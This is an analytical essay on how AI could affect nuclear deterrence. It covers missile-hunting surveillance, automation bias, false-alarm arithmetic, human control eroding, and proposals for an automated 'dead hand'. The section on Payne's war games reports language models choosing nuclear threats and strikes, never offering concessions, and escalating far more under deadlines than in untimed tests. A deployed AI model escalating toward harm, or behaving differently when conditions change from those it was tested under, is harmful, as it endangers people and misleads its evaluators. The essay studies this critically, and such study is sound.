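The danger grows if AI makes retaliatory forces easier to find. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argue that technology is making nuclear weapons harder to hide and protect, and that counterforce strikes, which are attacks on an enemy's nuclear forces, are becoming more feasible. They conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce capabilities and avoid reducing its arsenal. If it does, less secure states will have more reason to worry.

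A state can protect its missiles by putting them in hardened silos or by moving and concealing them. Press gives figures showing that silos have become easier to destroy. In the mid-1980s, half the warheads from the most accurate American ballistic missile would land within 183 metres of the target. By 2010 that distance was 90 to 120 metres for American missiles, and later upgrades have had an effect roughly equal to cutting it to 60 metres. Two warheads from a Minuteman III missile had about a 79% chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985 and have about a 96% chance today.

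If an attacker had a 96% chance of destroying each of 100 silos, and the results were independent, about four silos would survive on average and the chance of destroying all of them would be under 2%. Press also says that greater accuracy reduces the risk that one incoming warhead will disrupt another, so an attacker can now aim three or more at each silo. If each warhead had an independent 80% chance of success, as the 96% figure implies, three per silo would leave fewer than one silo standing on average, but the chance of destroying all 100 would be only about 45%.

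AI matters more for finding hidden missiles. Press describes how drones, undersea vehicles and ground sensors now supplement satellites and manned aircraft. Radar satellites can track moving objects, and some aircraft can watch a site continuously for long periods. AI can search the resulting data for faint signs of a launcher or submarine. Gottemoeller (2021), a former American arms control negotiator, also warned that ubiquitous sensors combined with data analysis might expose mobile missiles and submarines.

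The United States has tried to use AI in this way. DSIAC's *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program*, an undated notice from an American defence information centre, describes increased spending on secret research to help anticipate missile launches and track mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere. The programme's existence doesn't show that the technology works, but the North Korean government could worry about it even without proof that it does.

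Cheap satellites make this search more plausible than it was during the Cold War. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, compare the French SPOT satellites of the 1980s and 1990s with the SkySats now run by the company Planet. A SPOT satellite cost $200 million and could distinguish features about 10 metres across, while a SkySat costs less than $5 million and has a resolution of half a metre. Planet's 21 SkySats can photograph a given place six times a day on average, and the company plans to raise this to as many as 30.

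### Where a mobile launcher could have gone

Thirty photographs a day would still leave an average gap of 48 minutes between them. Even in 20 minutes, a launcher moving at 50 km/h could get anywhere within about 17 km of its last known position, a circle of about 870 square km. The area grows with the square of the time, as the table shows. Horowitz and colleagues say that Lieber and Press assumed a satellite pass every 24 minutes, with drones and other aircraft helping to fill the gaps.

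| Time since last sighting | Example | Farthest distance at 50 km/h | Possible area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | Illustrative delay before a weapon arrives | 17 km | 870 square km |
| 24 minutes | Satellite interval that Lieber and Press assumed | 20 km | 1,260 square km |
| 48 minutes | 30 evenly spaced satellite passes a day | 40 km | 5,030 square km |
| 4 hours | Six evenly spaced satellite passes a day | 200 km | 126,000 square km |

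These are upper limits, because a heavy launcher has to stay on roads or firm ground, and an attacker who knew the terrain could rule out much of the circle. Even so, if one warhead could disable any launcher within 5 km, the attacker would need at least 12 warheads for a single launcher to cover 870 square km.

Better surveillance would shorten the gap between sightings, but the launcher can keep moving after the attacker fires. The attacker could correct for this by sending the weapon new directions during its flight. Press explains that the United States has been reluctant to let nuclear weapons depend on outside signals because an enemy might corrupt the signals or use the receiver to break into the weapon's own systems. A drone waiting near the launcher could strike sooner, but it would first have to survive the enemy's air defences.

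The defender can also interfere with the search. Horowitz and colleagues object that Lieber and Press assume the attacker has full access to its sensors and data, which is more plausible in a surprise attack than after weeks of conventional war. By then the defender might have jammed or destroyed some of the sensors and dispersed its launchers among decoys. AI can also help with this deception, though Press expects algorithms to get better at detecting it as they learn from more data.

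### Why submarines are still hard to hunt

To destroy a missile submarine, a navy has to detect something, identify it as the right kind of submarine, locate it, and track it until a weapon arrives. Horowitz and colleagues say this can take hours or even days. The navy would probably have to do this for every enemy missile submarine at nearly the same time, since an attack on one would warn the others.

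AI could help a navy choose where to search and pick out a submarine's sound from the noise of the sea, but it does much less to overcome the physical obstacles. Small underwater drones have short-range sensors and need to return for power. Gliders that draw energy from differences in water temperature can stay out far longer, but they are too slow to follow a submarine. Drones can send only small amounts of data over short distances underwater, and relays on the surface or in the air can be jammed. The ship or aircraft carrying the weapon may also be far away when a drone finds the submarine.

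A navy hunting missile submarines could reduce the search area by watching narrow passages. According to Horowitz and colleagues, only Chinese and British missile submarines have to go through such passages to threaten their main targets, and China also has land-based missiles that can reach those targets. Britain relies on submarines alone, but an adversary would still need many sensors in those waters, and British forces could destroy or deceive the sensors.

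Experts disagree about how much these obstacles will matter. Johnson notes that a swarm of drones wouldn't need to cover the whole ocean, and cites a retired British admiral, John Gower, who thought a fairly even spread of sensors might support a workable search. Johnson also says that long-range drones are currently too slow to trail a submarine alone. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for their claim as it applied to American missile submarines. Those submarines are among the hardest targets, so the objection doesn't show that a less capable navy's submarines would be safe.

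In 2026 Horowitz still doubted that AI would soon expose these forces, but he expects the danger to be greater if AI, batteries and communications all improve faster than most experts assume.

Other writers think AI could remove the obstacles indirectly, by making military hardware much cheaper to design and build. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* suggests that AI-assisted research could cut these costs tenfold by the mid-2030s. A country with a lead in AI might then build enough infrastructure for a disarming strike before its rivals could respond. The newsletter essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, by pimpale, lists surveillance satellites, space-based missile defences and better guidance as the main requirements for such a strike. All three depend on known technology that is now too expensive or slow to deploy on the necessary scale.

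This argument deserves attention because it holds even if AI can't find submarines that today's sensors miss. The factories, launch sites and satellites it depends on take time to build, and a rival could see them. The rival would then have some chance to add decoys or missiles of its own, unless it was too far behind to do so quickly.

A leader would also have to trust the AI system. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the researcher Nikita Lalwani imagined telling a president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty, and asked whether he would believe it. Nobody could rehearse finding and destroying an entire enemy arsenal at once, and if the system missed one weapon, the attacker might lose a city.

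### Fear of a capability that may not work

Governments have seldom been satisfied with the reassurance that an attacker's doubts should give a defender. Press describes a long dispute over how likely retaliation has to be to deter an attack. Optimists hold that even a small chance of nuclear retaliation will deter almost anybody. Pessimists want retaliation to be assured, because deterrence has to work against an enraged or desperate enemy. Press says that almost all nuclear-armed states have sided with the pessimists when planning their own forces, with China the exception until recently.

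If he is right, a state may react to new surveillance long before a disarming strike becomes practical. Horowitz and colleagues warn that such a state may put its forces on higher alert or delegate authority to launch. The same surveillance can also reassure a rival by confirming that nobody is preparing to attack, according to an essay from CSIS, a Washington research institute.

The effect will probably differ between states. Fetter and Sankaran note that new technology could help states deceive an attacker, and that large groups of small satellites could make warning and communications harder to destroy than the few satellites now in high orbits. The United States and China can afford to build such systems, but North Korea and Pakistan would find it much harder, so the most insecure states could fall further behind.

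### Too few states to test the proposition

If North Korea adopted a dead hand in the next ten years and the United States did not, that would match the proposition's prediction, but it would be poor evidence that insecurity was the cause. North Korea is also a dictatorship, is much poorer than the United States and has weaker conventional forces. The same result would also follow from Horowitz's argument about autocrats, or from a theory that poor countries accept less reliable technology.

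Researchers would need to compare insecure democracies with secure autocracies to separate these explanations. There are only nine nuclear-armed states, and several are hard to classify. Russia is an autocracy that looks secure judging by its arsenal but insecure judging by its leaders' fears. Pakistan has elected governments but also a very powerful army. Israel is a democracy with little territory in which to hide missiles, but outsiders know little about how secure it thinks its nuclear weapons are because it does not officially acknowledge having them.

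Following one country over time would avoid some of these problems. China's form of government has stayed much the same while its nuclear force has grown. If China became less willing to take risks with automation as its missiles became harder to destroy, that would be some evidence that insecurity matters. But its AI industry and its rivalry with the United States have changed over the same years. China is also unlikely to disclose which nuclear systems it considered automating and decided not to.

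## The view that human control can erode without being given up

Some analysts think human control over nuclear weapons could weaken without any government deciding to weaken it. The leader would still make the final decision, and officials could truthfully say that a human was in the loop. But software would have filtered the warnings, written part of the intelligence and drawn up the options.

Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, gives a detailed version of this argument. He is a retired American general who led Project Maven, an early Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. He thinks that people already understand the danger of giving a machine launch authority, and that states can forbid it fairly easily. He worries more that AI will give leaders false confidence in their information, perhaps without their knowing that AI helped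 produce it. In 2025 he saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but he thought it was almost certain to spread into neighbouring systems.

### How sensible decisions add up

The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and far more sensors, networks and conventional weapons feed or could feed information into them. Many offices run this equipment, and each may have a good reason to adopt AI.

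In an invented example, an intelligence agency uses a language model to summarise reports because its analysts cannot read them all. A navy uses image recognition to count the submarines in an enemy's ports. A planning staff uses another model to draft options faster. Each tests its own tool, keeps a person in charge of it and finds that it saves time, and none has automated a nuclear decision.

Then the image software misreads a few photographs and reports that several submarines have left port. The summary describes the enemy as dispersing its submarines but omits the evidence. A warning officer reads the summary and becomes more willing to believe the next alarm. The planning model uses the same summary and ranks the fastest responses first. The leader now has what look like three independent reasons to fear an attack, but all three come from one mistake. People approved every step, but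 none of them could see the whole process.

Shanahan calls these cascading effects. He also warns of emergent behaviour, meaning unprogrammed results that arise when several systems interact. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks across several systems with little supervision, could make both problems worse. Shanahan expects that enforcing limits on an agent will be much harder than directing it to a task.

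He considers language models a more immediate danger than they appear, because staff can use them for ordinary work far from any nuclear office. The chatbot error that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in 2026 spread this way, in a report that looked like any other. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. This would help, but somebody summarising the report could easily leave the disclosure out, and readers would learn little from the label if nearly every report carried it.

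One objection is that leaders have always depended on information that other people filtered. Human analysts misread photographs too, and Shanahan accepts that some of the effects may differ little from those of the past. AI could still make a difference because ten offices using the same model may all make the same mistake, whereas ten analysts will usually make different ones. The leader would then mistake the offices' agreement for confirmation.

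In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026), who directs the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, is more concerned about time and choice. Kimball expects AI-enabled warfare to leave leaders less time for judgement. Commanders under pressure may then choose from a list of responses generated by an algorithm, and the list may omit creative solutions that a person would have thought of. A leader who chooses freely among four options has lost some control if software discarded a better fifth one. Human planners also overlook options, so AI could equally well make the list longer.

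Kimball argues that keeping a human in the loop is necessary but not sufficient, because states haven't agreed on what the principle means and can't hold one another to it. He suggests automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation, regular reports on military use of AI, and independent audits. He also wants states to abandon plans for prompt nuclear retaliation. This last proposal may be the most useful, though it has little to do with AI, because a leader who doesn't have to respond within minutes has time to ask where a report came from.

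Checking is already under pressure in conventional war. The American military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets during the 2026 war against Iran, which greatly shortened the targeting process. Agahi cites the strike on an elementary school in Minab on 28 February, which killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, as a warning about assessments based on intelligence that nobody has adequately verified. Armed forces hit the wrong buildings long before they had AI, so the case is better evidence about the harm poor checking can do than about the software's quality.

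### What one alarm is worth

Even a very good detector can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. The following numbers are invented, but they show why. Suppose that:

- an attack is under way in 1 of every 10,000 observation periods
- the detector catches 99% of attacks
- it raises a false alarm in 0.1% of quiet periods.

In a million periods there would be 100 attacks, and the detector would catch 99 of them. The 999,900 quiet periods would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of the roughly 1,099 alarms, or about 9%, would be real. An officer who knew that the detector "catches 99% of attacks" might easily think an alarm was 99% likely to be real.

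The general formula is

chance that an alarm is real = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the chance of an attack in a given period, d is the share of attacks that the detector catches, and f is the share of quiet periods with a false alarm. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Illustrative assumption | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| Original example | 9% |
| False alarms in 0.01% of quiet periods | 50% |
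| Attack in 1 of 10 million periods | 0.01% |
| Attack in 1 of 100 periods | 91% |
| Two detectors sound, with independent errors | 99% |
| Two detectors sound, but the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 16% |

The attack rate in the original example is much too high. If each period lasted a day, there would be a nuclear attack about every 27 years, yet no nuclear-armed state has ever suffered one. If the chance of an attack in each period were 1 in 10 million, only about one alarm in 10,000 would be real.

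In a severe crisis, however, an attack is more likely, and an officer should take the same alarm more seriously. A mistake elsewhere can therefore do a lot of damage. If the false report about submarines persuades the officer that the chance of an attack is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, the officer's estimate of the chance that the alarm is real rises from 9% to 91%, even though the detector hasn't changed and the officer has reasoned correctly from the intelligence.

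Two detectors help a great deal if their mistakes are independent, but much less if they share a weakness. A leader who sees two alarms would probably find it hard to tell whether the chance of a real attack was closer to 99% or 16%.

### Why nobody knows the error rates

A real warning officer would have even less to go on, because nobody could supply these percentages with much confidence.

To be 95% sure that a detector catches at least 99% of attacks, engineers would need to see it catch about 300 in a row. They have no real attacks to test it on, so they would have to use simulated ones, which can only include the kinds of attack that their designers thought of.

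False alarms are easier to study, because there are plenty of quiet days. If a detector went 3,000 independent periods without a false alarm, engineers could be 95% sure that its false-alarm rate was below 0.1%. To be equally sure that the rate was below 0.01%, they would need 30,000 periods. If each lasted a day, that would take 82 years, and they might have to start again after a major software update.

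Most of those quiet days would also be poor tests of the detector, because it matters most in a crisis, when an enemy may be moving its forces, jamming sensors or firing conventional missiles. A system that almost never raises a false alarm in peacetime might do so far more often then. This matters more than whether it would miss a few real attacks. If the detector in the example caught only 90% of attacks, an alarm would still be about 8% likely to be real, but if false alarms were ten times as common, the figure would fall to about 1%.

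### Whether people catch a machine's mistakes

If nobody knows how often the machine is wrong, safety depends on someone doubting it at the right moment, as a Soviet officer did in 1983. Psychologists have studied how well people recognize when to doubt less dangerous machines.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people performing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Horowitz reports that people without the computer did better at monitoring. Those with it missed events it had not pointed out (errors of omission) and followed its advice even when this contradicted their training and other, completely accurate instruments (errors of commission).

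Both errors could occur in nuclear warning. An officer who relies on software to pick out suspicious activity may overlook what it misses, and one who accepts a false alarm may ignore a radar screen that shows nothing. The participants in the experiment had one advantage over these officers, since they could check the software against perfectly reliable instruments. But they were not deciding whether to report a nuclear attack. The stakes might make an officer more careful than the participants were, or stress might make the officer rely on the software more.

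The shootdowns of friendly aircraft by American Patriot air-defence batteries in 2003 show that the bias can be deadly in war. On 23 March, a battery mistook a returning British Tornado for an enemy missile and destroyed it, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Horowitz attributes these deaths to false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe.

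The low base rate probably mattered here too. Far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles were flying near the Patriot batteries, so even a rare misidentification was likely to happen eventually. The crews were expecting missile attacks and had to decide very quickly. A warning officer would face a similar combination of rare threats, little time and a machine that was usually right. But no one can infer from two shootdowns how often such an officer would make the same mistake.

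People who know more about AI may be better at judging when to trust it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this by having 9,000 adults in nine countries perform an identification task with help from a human or an AI adviser. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the AI adviser. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most.

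This is encouraging for anyone who wants to train officers, but the experiment compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI, so it doesn't show that a course would produce the same difference. The participants were also members of the public, and even an AI expert might know little about the faults of a particular warning system.

### Overtrust, undertrust and calibration

Horowitz uses these findings in a three-stage model of how users judge a technology. They overrate it in the automation bias period, underrate it in the trust gap period and judge it accurately in the calibrated period. In the first period, a military may take risks in a crisis because it overrates its surveillance and warning systems. The distrust that follows early accidents may also help explain past slumps in AI investment.

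The model resembles the "hype cycle" that the consulting firm Gartner uses to describe new products. Horowitz acknowledges that some technologies don't follow the cycle, and that individuals and organisations will move through its stages differently. DVD players, for example, improved steadily, and people's expectations rose with them. The model therefore helps organise the problem but can't predict when a given military will have learned to use a given system.

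"AI" covers many tools, and the same person may overtrust one and undertrust another. An analyst who has learned, correctly, that a language model summarises long documents well may also believe its estimate of an enemy's intentions. The tools also keep changing. An office might spend two years learning how one model behaves, only for its supplier to replace it with another that makes different mistakes.

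Calibration also requires feedback. An analyst can often check a translation or a count of parked aircraft, and will do so many times a year, but gets far less practice with nuclear warning.

### Whether training can make up for rare alerts

The main reply to this view is that militaries can train people to resist automation bias. Horowitz thinks they have strong reasons to do so, and that everyone from warning officers to senior policymakers who uses algorithms needs to understand what they can and cannot do. He also expects the problem to ease as a generation that uses algorithms every day reaches positions of authority.

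Some experimental evidence supports training. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people operate a simulated industrial process with an automated aid for diagnosing faults. The researchers exposed some of them to failures of the aid during training, and these participants later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only seen it work. A warning centre could do the same by letting officers see its software fail in exercises.

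But a laboratory can test people soon after they have seen a failure, while a warning officer may go years between failures. If the detector in the earlier example made one observation a day, it would produce a false alarm about every 2.7 years, so an officer in a three-year posting would see about one. If engineers made false alarms ten times rarer, they would come about every 27 years, and most officers would never see one. The better detector would be safer in general, but its operators would have less practice at doubting it. On the same assumptions, an alarm would still have only a 50% chance of being real.

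Officers could also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Every warning of a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed state has been false so far. An officer could therefore treat every warning as a false alarm and be right each time until a real attack, without having learned to tell real warnings from false ones.

Exercises can supply the missing cases, but only as their designers imagine them. Officers who know they are in an exercise won't feel the same pressure, and hiding it from them can be dangerous. The American false alarm of November 1979 began with a training tape in an operational computer.

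Everyday familiarity with AI could make people more wary of it or more trusting. Someone who has used algorithms since childhood has seen them make many mistakes, but has also relied on them thousands of times without harm. The computer in Skitka and colleagues' experiment was usually right, which was part of what made it dangerous.

Training therefore seems most promising for the intelligence and planning tools that staff use every day, which also worry Shanahan most. It can do less for the officer who has to judge a rare alarm, and perhaps least for the head of government, who has little time to study the software behind a briefing.

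### Setting a limit on the risk of an accidental launch

Some critics would rather judge the whole system by its results than rely on a promise to keep humans in the loop. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) point out that trusting a machine too much or too little can distort a decision even if the machine works as intended. They fear that such a promise may offer only an "illusion of safety".

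Their model is the regulation of civilian nuclear power. American regulators at first prescribed particular safety features, and later also set targets for how rarely accidents should happen. By 1986 they had a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of a reactor's operation. Saltini and Pan suggest that states adopt a similar limit for accidental nuclear launches, such as a 1 in 10 million chance per year. This is ten times as strict as the reactor benchmark, though a nuclear war could be far more than ten times as bad as a reactor accident. They accept that even the lowest achievable risk might be too high.

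Engineers would estimate the risk with an event tree, which follows a fault through each safeguard that might stop it. Saltini and Pan describe one that starts with an AI system "hallucinating" a threat, meaning that it generates false data. Backup systems might correct the data, or officers might check the original sensors. If neither happened, the false threat could lead to a recommendation to strike.

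Some invented numbers show how this would work. Suppose a false threat appears once in ten years. The backup system misses 1 in 100, officers miss 1 in 100 of those that remain, and the leader orders a launch in 1 of every 1,000 cases that get that far. The yearly risk is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00000001

or 1 in 100 million, comfortably below the limit. But suppose the officers now check the alarm with software that shares the backup system's flaws, and so miss half of the false threats that the backup system missed. The risk rises to 1 in 2 million, five times the limit. If AI-written advice also made the leader ten times as likely to order a launch, it would be 1 in 200,000. The state would have the same number of safeguards as before, with people in the same places.

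The method is useful because it makes planners say which safeguards depend on one another, but it's much less convincing as proof that a system is safe. Nobody can observe a command system for tens of millions of years, so the final figure has to be calculated by multiplying estimates, and the most important estimates concern human behaviour under extreme stress. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that these techniques handle human and organisational failures poorly, and they think states might be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. They still think the attempt would be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

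### Language models as leaders in simulated crises

Calculations of this kind depend on assumptions about what advice AI systems would give in a crisis. A widely reported experiment seemed to offer some evidence in February 2026. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) announced that AI models had threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios.

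The original paper is Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which had not been peer reviewed, according to Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's, had three language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games could last up to 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

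On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gave each option a number for scoring but showed the models only the descriptions.

The table gives the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached a given level.

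| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat of a strategic strike or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne's paper gives two 95% figures, which explains some of the confusion in the press. In 95% of games, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which can be as mild as announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. Payne also reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, counting actions at level 450 or above. But two of the options above 450 are threats to attack cities, and a model could choose one without having used a weapon. So the second figure may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons, although they clearly used them often.

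GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Its median peak escalation score rose to 900, from 175 in games without a deadline, where 175 means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. Against other models, it lost every game without a deadline and won 75% of those with one. Payne cautions that the deadline games also used different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the two effects. Even so, somebody who had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have thought it much more restrained than it was.

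### How the rules encouraged escalation

The scoring system rewarded aggressive play. After each turn, the side that had chosen the higher option gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Both sides lost forces, but the territorial score did not penalize civilian deaths. Threats to attack cities earned little territory unless one side had already used a nuclear weapon, so first use made later threats more valuable. A human who wanted to win under these rules might also have used nuclear weapons.

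Some scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, the models read that the enemy was preparing a massive first strike and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, the side with more territory at the deadline won everything. These instructions are reasonable for studying models under pressure, but they make the overall percentages a poor guide to how models would behave in an ordinary crisis.

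Payne also included accidents. When a model chose a nuclear action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the game would escalate it by one to three steps, without telling the opponent that this was unintended. Only three all-out attacks occurred in the tournament. Accidents caused two of them, and Gemini deliberately chose the third. In one of the accidents, GPT-5.2 chose several tactical strikes, and the game turned them into an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises how Payne designed and interpreted the rule. Accidents are a real danger in a crisis, but these two outcomes can't show that a model chose all-out war.

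A different team reported less alarming results in an essay for War on the Rocks. Their models found ways out of the crisis in the first version of the game, and again when the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use became common only when the researchers told that side to resolve a long-standing dispute on its own terms. The objective people give a model may therefore matter as much as the weapons it has.

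The same essay mentions a suggestion by Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie that the models escalate because so much of their training text deals with coercion. This is plausible, since the literature on nuclear strategy contains many plans for limited nuclear war. But it can't be the whole explanation if the same models escalate under some instructions but not others.

Payne had no human players to compare with his models. He cites a 2024 experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues, which he says found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. Payne acknowledges that his 21 games are too few to support firm statistics. Newer models have since replaced the three he tested.

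### From simulated leader to adviser

Payne doesn't think anybody plans to let a language model launch nuclear weapons. He told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions, and that he expects them to do so more. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the British defence institute RUSI, similarly argues that AI will matter mainly by influencing how people think about escalation and bargaining.

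His simulation can show some of what a government should check before using such an adviser. The models had eight ways to make concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and never used any of them. The scoring partly explains this, because a side that conceded would usually lose territory. But if a model also omits concessions when a planner asks it for options, the leader may never consider them. This is the narrow range of options that Kimball fears, and planners could test for it by asking the same model for advice under several descriptions of the same crisis.

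The simulation can't show whether a person would follow the advice. A president might reject a recommendation to use nuclear weapons because it came from a machine, or might accept a milder one and never learn what the model had left out. A model asked to list options may also behave differently from one told to act as an embattled leader and win. A commentary in War on the Rocks makes the related point that such games provide data on language models, not on the human behaviour that underlies conflict.

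To study AI as an adviser, researchers would need to run war games in which people play the leader. They could give experienced officials the same crisis and randomly assign them advice from an AI system, advice from a human, or no advice. In some games the advice would rest on a planted error, such as a false report that submarines had left port. The researchers could then measure how often the officials noticed the error, whether they asked for options they hadn't been offered, and how much the time available affected both.

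## The view that automatic retaliation strengthens deterrence

Most writers on AI and nuclear weapons think automatic launch should be avoided, but a few think it could prevent a nuclear war. The best-known argument for it is *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), by the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin. They argue that an enemy may be tempted to attack if it thinks it can keep the US president from responding, and that a system certain to respond would remove that temptation.

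### The case for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin start from the time a president has to respond to an attack, which has been shrinking since the 1950s. Soviet bombers needed hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut this to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. They quote an engineer who thought hypersonic cruise missiles might hit six minutes after launch. Other cruise missiles are slower but can fly low and take roundabout routes to avoid radar, so an enemy might use them to destroy parts of the command system before the main attack.

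If any step between detection and launch is delayed, the leaders could die before they can retaliate. Lowther and McGiffin think deterrence depends on enemies believing this can't happen. They also think new Russian and Chinese weapons are weakening that belief.

They consider three remedies that don't involve AI:

- The United States could make its forces better able to survive a first strike, for example by moving missiles from silos onto roads and railways. It would then have to accept many American deaths, and perhaps the loss of its leaders, before it responded.
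- It could plan to strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming.
- It could put its own fast missiles near Russia and China, so that they faced the same danger and had a reason to negotiate.

Lowther and McGiffin see drawbacks in all of these and offer a fourth option, a command system based on AI. The president would decide in advance how to answer each kind of attack. The AI would detect an attack, pick the matching response and direct forces to carry it out.

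The article is more tentative than its title. Lowther and McGiffin accept that AI often fails, and that no system can practise nuclear war repeatedly the way a program can practise the board game Go. They say their main concern is the shrinking time to respond to an attack, whichever remedy the country chooses.

Five years later they were more definite, describing a system with two modes in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. After an election, the new president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and show the president the pre-selected response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would authorise that response itself. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the enemy. As a safeguard, several differently designed algorithms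 would assess the same data, and a person would step in if the results conflicted.

### Objections to the proposal

The manual mode is easier to defend. Lowther and McGiffin point out that presidents don't take part in the military's regular nuclear exercises, so a president might have less than ten minutes to make a decision he had never rehearsed. Rehearsal would be useful, but it doesn't require AI.

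Showing the president a suggested response also invites automation bias, which Horowitz counted against the proposal. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019), a reply to the original article, describes pilots in simulations who trusted an automated engine-fire warning and then wrongly told the experimenters that other evidence had confirmed it. A president might find a computer's recommendation especially hard to reject if he had chosen it himself earlier.

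In automatic mode, no president judges whether a warning is real, so the decision to retaliate depends on how well the machine recognises an attack. Lowther and McGiffin say their approach avoids giving AI decision-making authority, because the president has already chosen the responses. But the machine would still decide whether there was an attack and which scenario was happening. Agreement among several algorithms would not help if they all received the same false data, as they would have from the 1979 training tape. The president's choices might also be out of date, since a response chosen in peacetime could be disastrous during ceasefire talks.

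The American system would also act earlier than Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand" system, which checked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and a broken link to the leadership. In automatic mode, Lowther and McGiffin's system could respond to weapons still in flight. It would therefore automate launch on warning, so a false alarm could trigger it. A system that waited for explosions would be much harder to trigger by mistake.

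A slower system of this kind is more plausibly stabilising, because leaders who are sure of retaliation can wait out a doubtful warning. Lowther and McGiffin credit Perimeter with giving Soviet leaders that option. But the argument is weaker for the United States, whose submarines could retaliate even if every missile silo were destroyed. The United States would still need to ensure that someone survived to give the order and could communicate with the submarines, but better communications and protected successors could help with that without automating launch.

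In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) replied to Lowther and McGiffin within a month that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue". A 2026 ChinaTalk discussion argued that the United States doesn't need an automated nuclear chain of command but Russia does. This fits the view that insecure states have more to gain from automation.

### Threats that nobody can call off

Even a state that is sure it could retaliate may struggle to convince others that it would. Retaliating after a nuclear attack cannot bring back the dead and may provoke further strikes. Starting a nuclear war over a smaller dispute makes even less sense if the enemy can retaliate. An enemy that understands this may decide the threat is empty.

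The economist Thomas Schelling proposed getting around the problem with what he called a "threat that leaves something to chance". He imagined two mountain climbers tied together. If one threatens to jump, the other has no reason to believe it, since both would die. But if the first moves closer to the edge, the risk that both will fall increases, and the second may give in. The game of chicken is similar. Two drivers race toward each other, and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other must either swerve or crash.

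Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, apply this reasoning to nuclear automation. Leaders can commit themselves in other ways, such as threatening in public, putting missiles on high alert or giving launch authority to officers. But these all still require a person to decide to launch, and that person may hesitate. The prospect that a launch would be suicidal won't stop a computer unless it is programmed to take that into account.

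A simple inequality shows when such a threat should work. Suppose one state threatens to use nuclear weapons if another crosses a red line. The target crosses it if

S > (q − e) × D

where:

- S is the value the target places on crossing the line
- D is the harm from a nuclear strike
- q is the chance of a strike if the target crosses the line
- e is the chance of a strike if it does not.

In an invented example, S is a tenth of D, so the target will accept up to 10 points of added risk. Under human control, q is 10% and e is 2%. Crossing the line adds only 8 points, so the target crosses. With an automated system, q rises to 30% and e to 5%. Crossing now adds 25 points, so the target backs down. But if the system is unreliable enough to raise e to 22%, crossing again adds only 8 points, and the target has no more reason to obey than it had under human control. An automated system is therefore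 useful for coercion only if defying it is dangerous and obeying it is fairly safe.

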